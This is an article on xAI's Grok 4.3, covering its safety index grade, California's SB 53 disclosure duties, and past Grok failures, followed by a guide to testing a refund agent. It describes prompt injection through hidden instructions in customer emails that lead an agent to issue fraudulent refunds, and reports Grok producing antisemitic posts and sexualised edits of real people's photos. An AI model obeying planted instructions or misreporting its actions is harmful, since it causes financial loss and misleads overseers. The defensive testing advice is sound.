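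Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI an F in July and ranked it seventh of nine companies, down from fourth. Its reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking breached limits to release decisions. The institute campaigns on large-scale AI risks, which affects what it measures, but independent experts set the grades. xAI didn't answer the institute's survey. The risk-testing part of the assessment also used Grok 4.1, so the grade is evidence about the company and not a test of Grok 4.3.

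### What California requires

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* has applied since 1 January 2026. A developer of frontier models must publish a report no later than the release of a new model or a substantially changed one. The report has to give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, as well as a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of:

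1. their assessments of catastrophic risk
2. the results
3. how far outside evaluators took part
4. any other steps they took under their own safety framework

A model card can meet all these requirements. The law also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported in 2025 that xAI violated a new policy almost immediately when it released Grok Code Fast 1. The state's attorney general enforces fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards For Frontier AI Safety Disclosures*.

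xAI almost certainly counts as a large developer. The threshold is $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliated companies, as National Law Review explains, and xAI belongs to SpaceX. Its December framework also states that it complies with the law.

Whether Grok 4.3 counts as a frontier model is less certain. The model must have taken more than 10^26 calculations to train, and xAI hasn't published a figure. A common estimate is six calculations for each parameter and each token of training text. If Grok 4.3 has about 500 billion parameters, as Musk's comments on Grok 4.5 may imply, the result depends on the amount of text:

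- 30 trillion tokens: 6 × 500 billion × 30 trillion = 9 × 10^25, just under the limit
- 40 trillion tokens: 6 × 500 billion × 40 trillion = 1.2 × 10^26, just over it

xAI says only that it trains its models on "trillions to tens of trillions" of tokens. The true figure would be lower if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and higher once later stages of training are included. xAI could also argue that Grok 4.3 was a minor update to Grok 4.20 and needed no new report, but that would be an awkward argument for a model it sold as its most intelligent.

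Grok 4.3 therefore probably falls under the law. If it does, the lack of a public report would be a breach. Neither a regulator nor anyone else seems to have published an assessment of xAI's compliance for this model.

xAI has resisted a separate California law on disclosing training data. It is challenging that law on the grounds that it would expose trade secrets, while OpenAI and Anthropic have published their summaries, according to Hattingh, a legal commentator.

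Even a complete report on Grok 4.3 would leave most buyers with questions. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A company worried that the model might issue improper refunds or write abusive replies would need other evidence.

### Earlier failures

In July 2025, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised, blaming code that fed instructions to the chatbot and saying the underlying model was not the cause. It removed the code and published the new instructions.

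Around the start of 2026, people used Grok on X to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. X first limited image generation to paying users, then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Çelebi (2025) had already reported in May 2025, in an article about xAI missing its own deadline for a safety framework, that Grok would remove clothing from photos of women on request.

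The image scandal has little direct bearing on Grok 4.3's API, which produces only text. The antisemitic posts are more relevant because they show how much a model's instructions can change its behaviour. In xAI's simulated audits, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse 32 per cent of the time when the system message encouraged it, compared with 20 per cent for Grok 4.1. xAI attributes the increase to better instruction following. A company should therefore restrict who can edit its system message and test every change.

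### Before the model acts without supervision

xAI says Grok 4.20 isn't meant for high-risk decisions in medicine, law or finance without human oversight, and it repeats this advice for Grok 4.5 and 4.6. It would be reckless to assume that Grok 4.3 is an exception. A lender can let it find clauses in a contract, but a person should decide whether to grant the loan.

For less serious work, the first thing to settle is how much damage the agent could do. Suppose a shop wants Grok 4.3 to issue refunds. It receives 1,000 emails a month, and five contain hidden instructions to pay out money. If one attack in three succeeds, as with Grok 4.20, the expected monthly loss is:

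- With an average fraudulent refund of £400: 5 × 1/3 × £400 ≈ £667
- With a limit of £50 per refund: 5 × 1/3 × £50 ≈ £83

The limit has to be in the shop's own program, where no email can change it. The program also needs a limit on the daily total, since an attacker who finds a trick that works will use it again.

The shop should then take these steps before it lets the agent act alone:

1. Ask xAI or the cloud company in writing for the Grok 4.3 card and any results on hidden instructions.
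2. Test the whole system as customers will use it, with the same supplier, reasoning effort, system message and filters.
3. Send it abusive messages, requests for illegal help and attempts to talk it out of its rules, in every language the shop serves.
4. Hide instructions in test emails, attachments and product reviews, and check whether the agent follows them.
5. Compare what the agent tells customers with the shop's records. If it says it has issued a refund, the payment should exist.
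6. Run it for several weeks with staff approving each action, and record every one they reject.

The more attacks the shop tries without success, the lower the true success rate is likely to be. If 300 varied attacks all fail, the rate is probably below 1 per cent, by the same reasoning as for impostors in xAI's voice checks. This estimate applies only to attacks like those tested, so the shop should add new kinds as they become known.

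If the results are good, the agent can begin with small refunds to customers whose returns the warehouse has already logged. Staff should approve anything larger and check a random sample of the rest. At least one person on every shift needs to be able to cut off the agent's access to payments, and the shop should practise doing this before the agent goes live.
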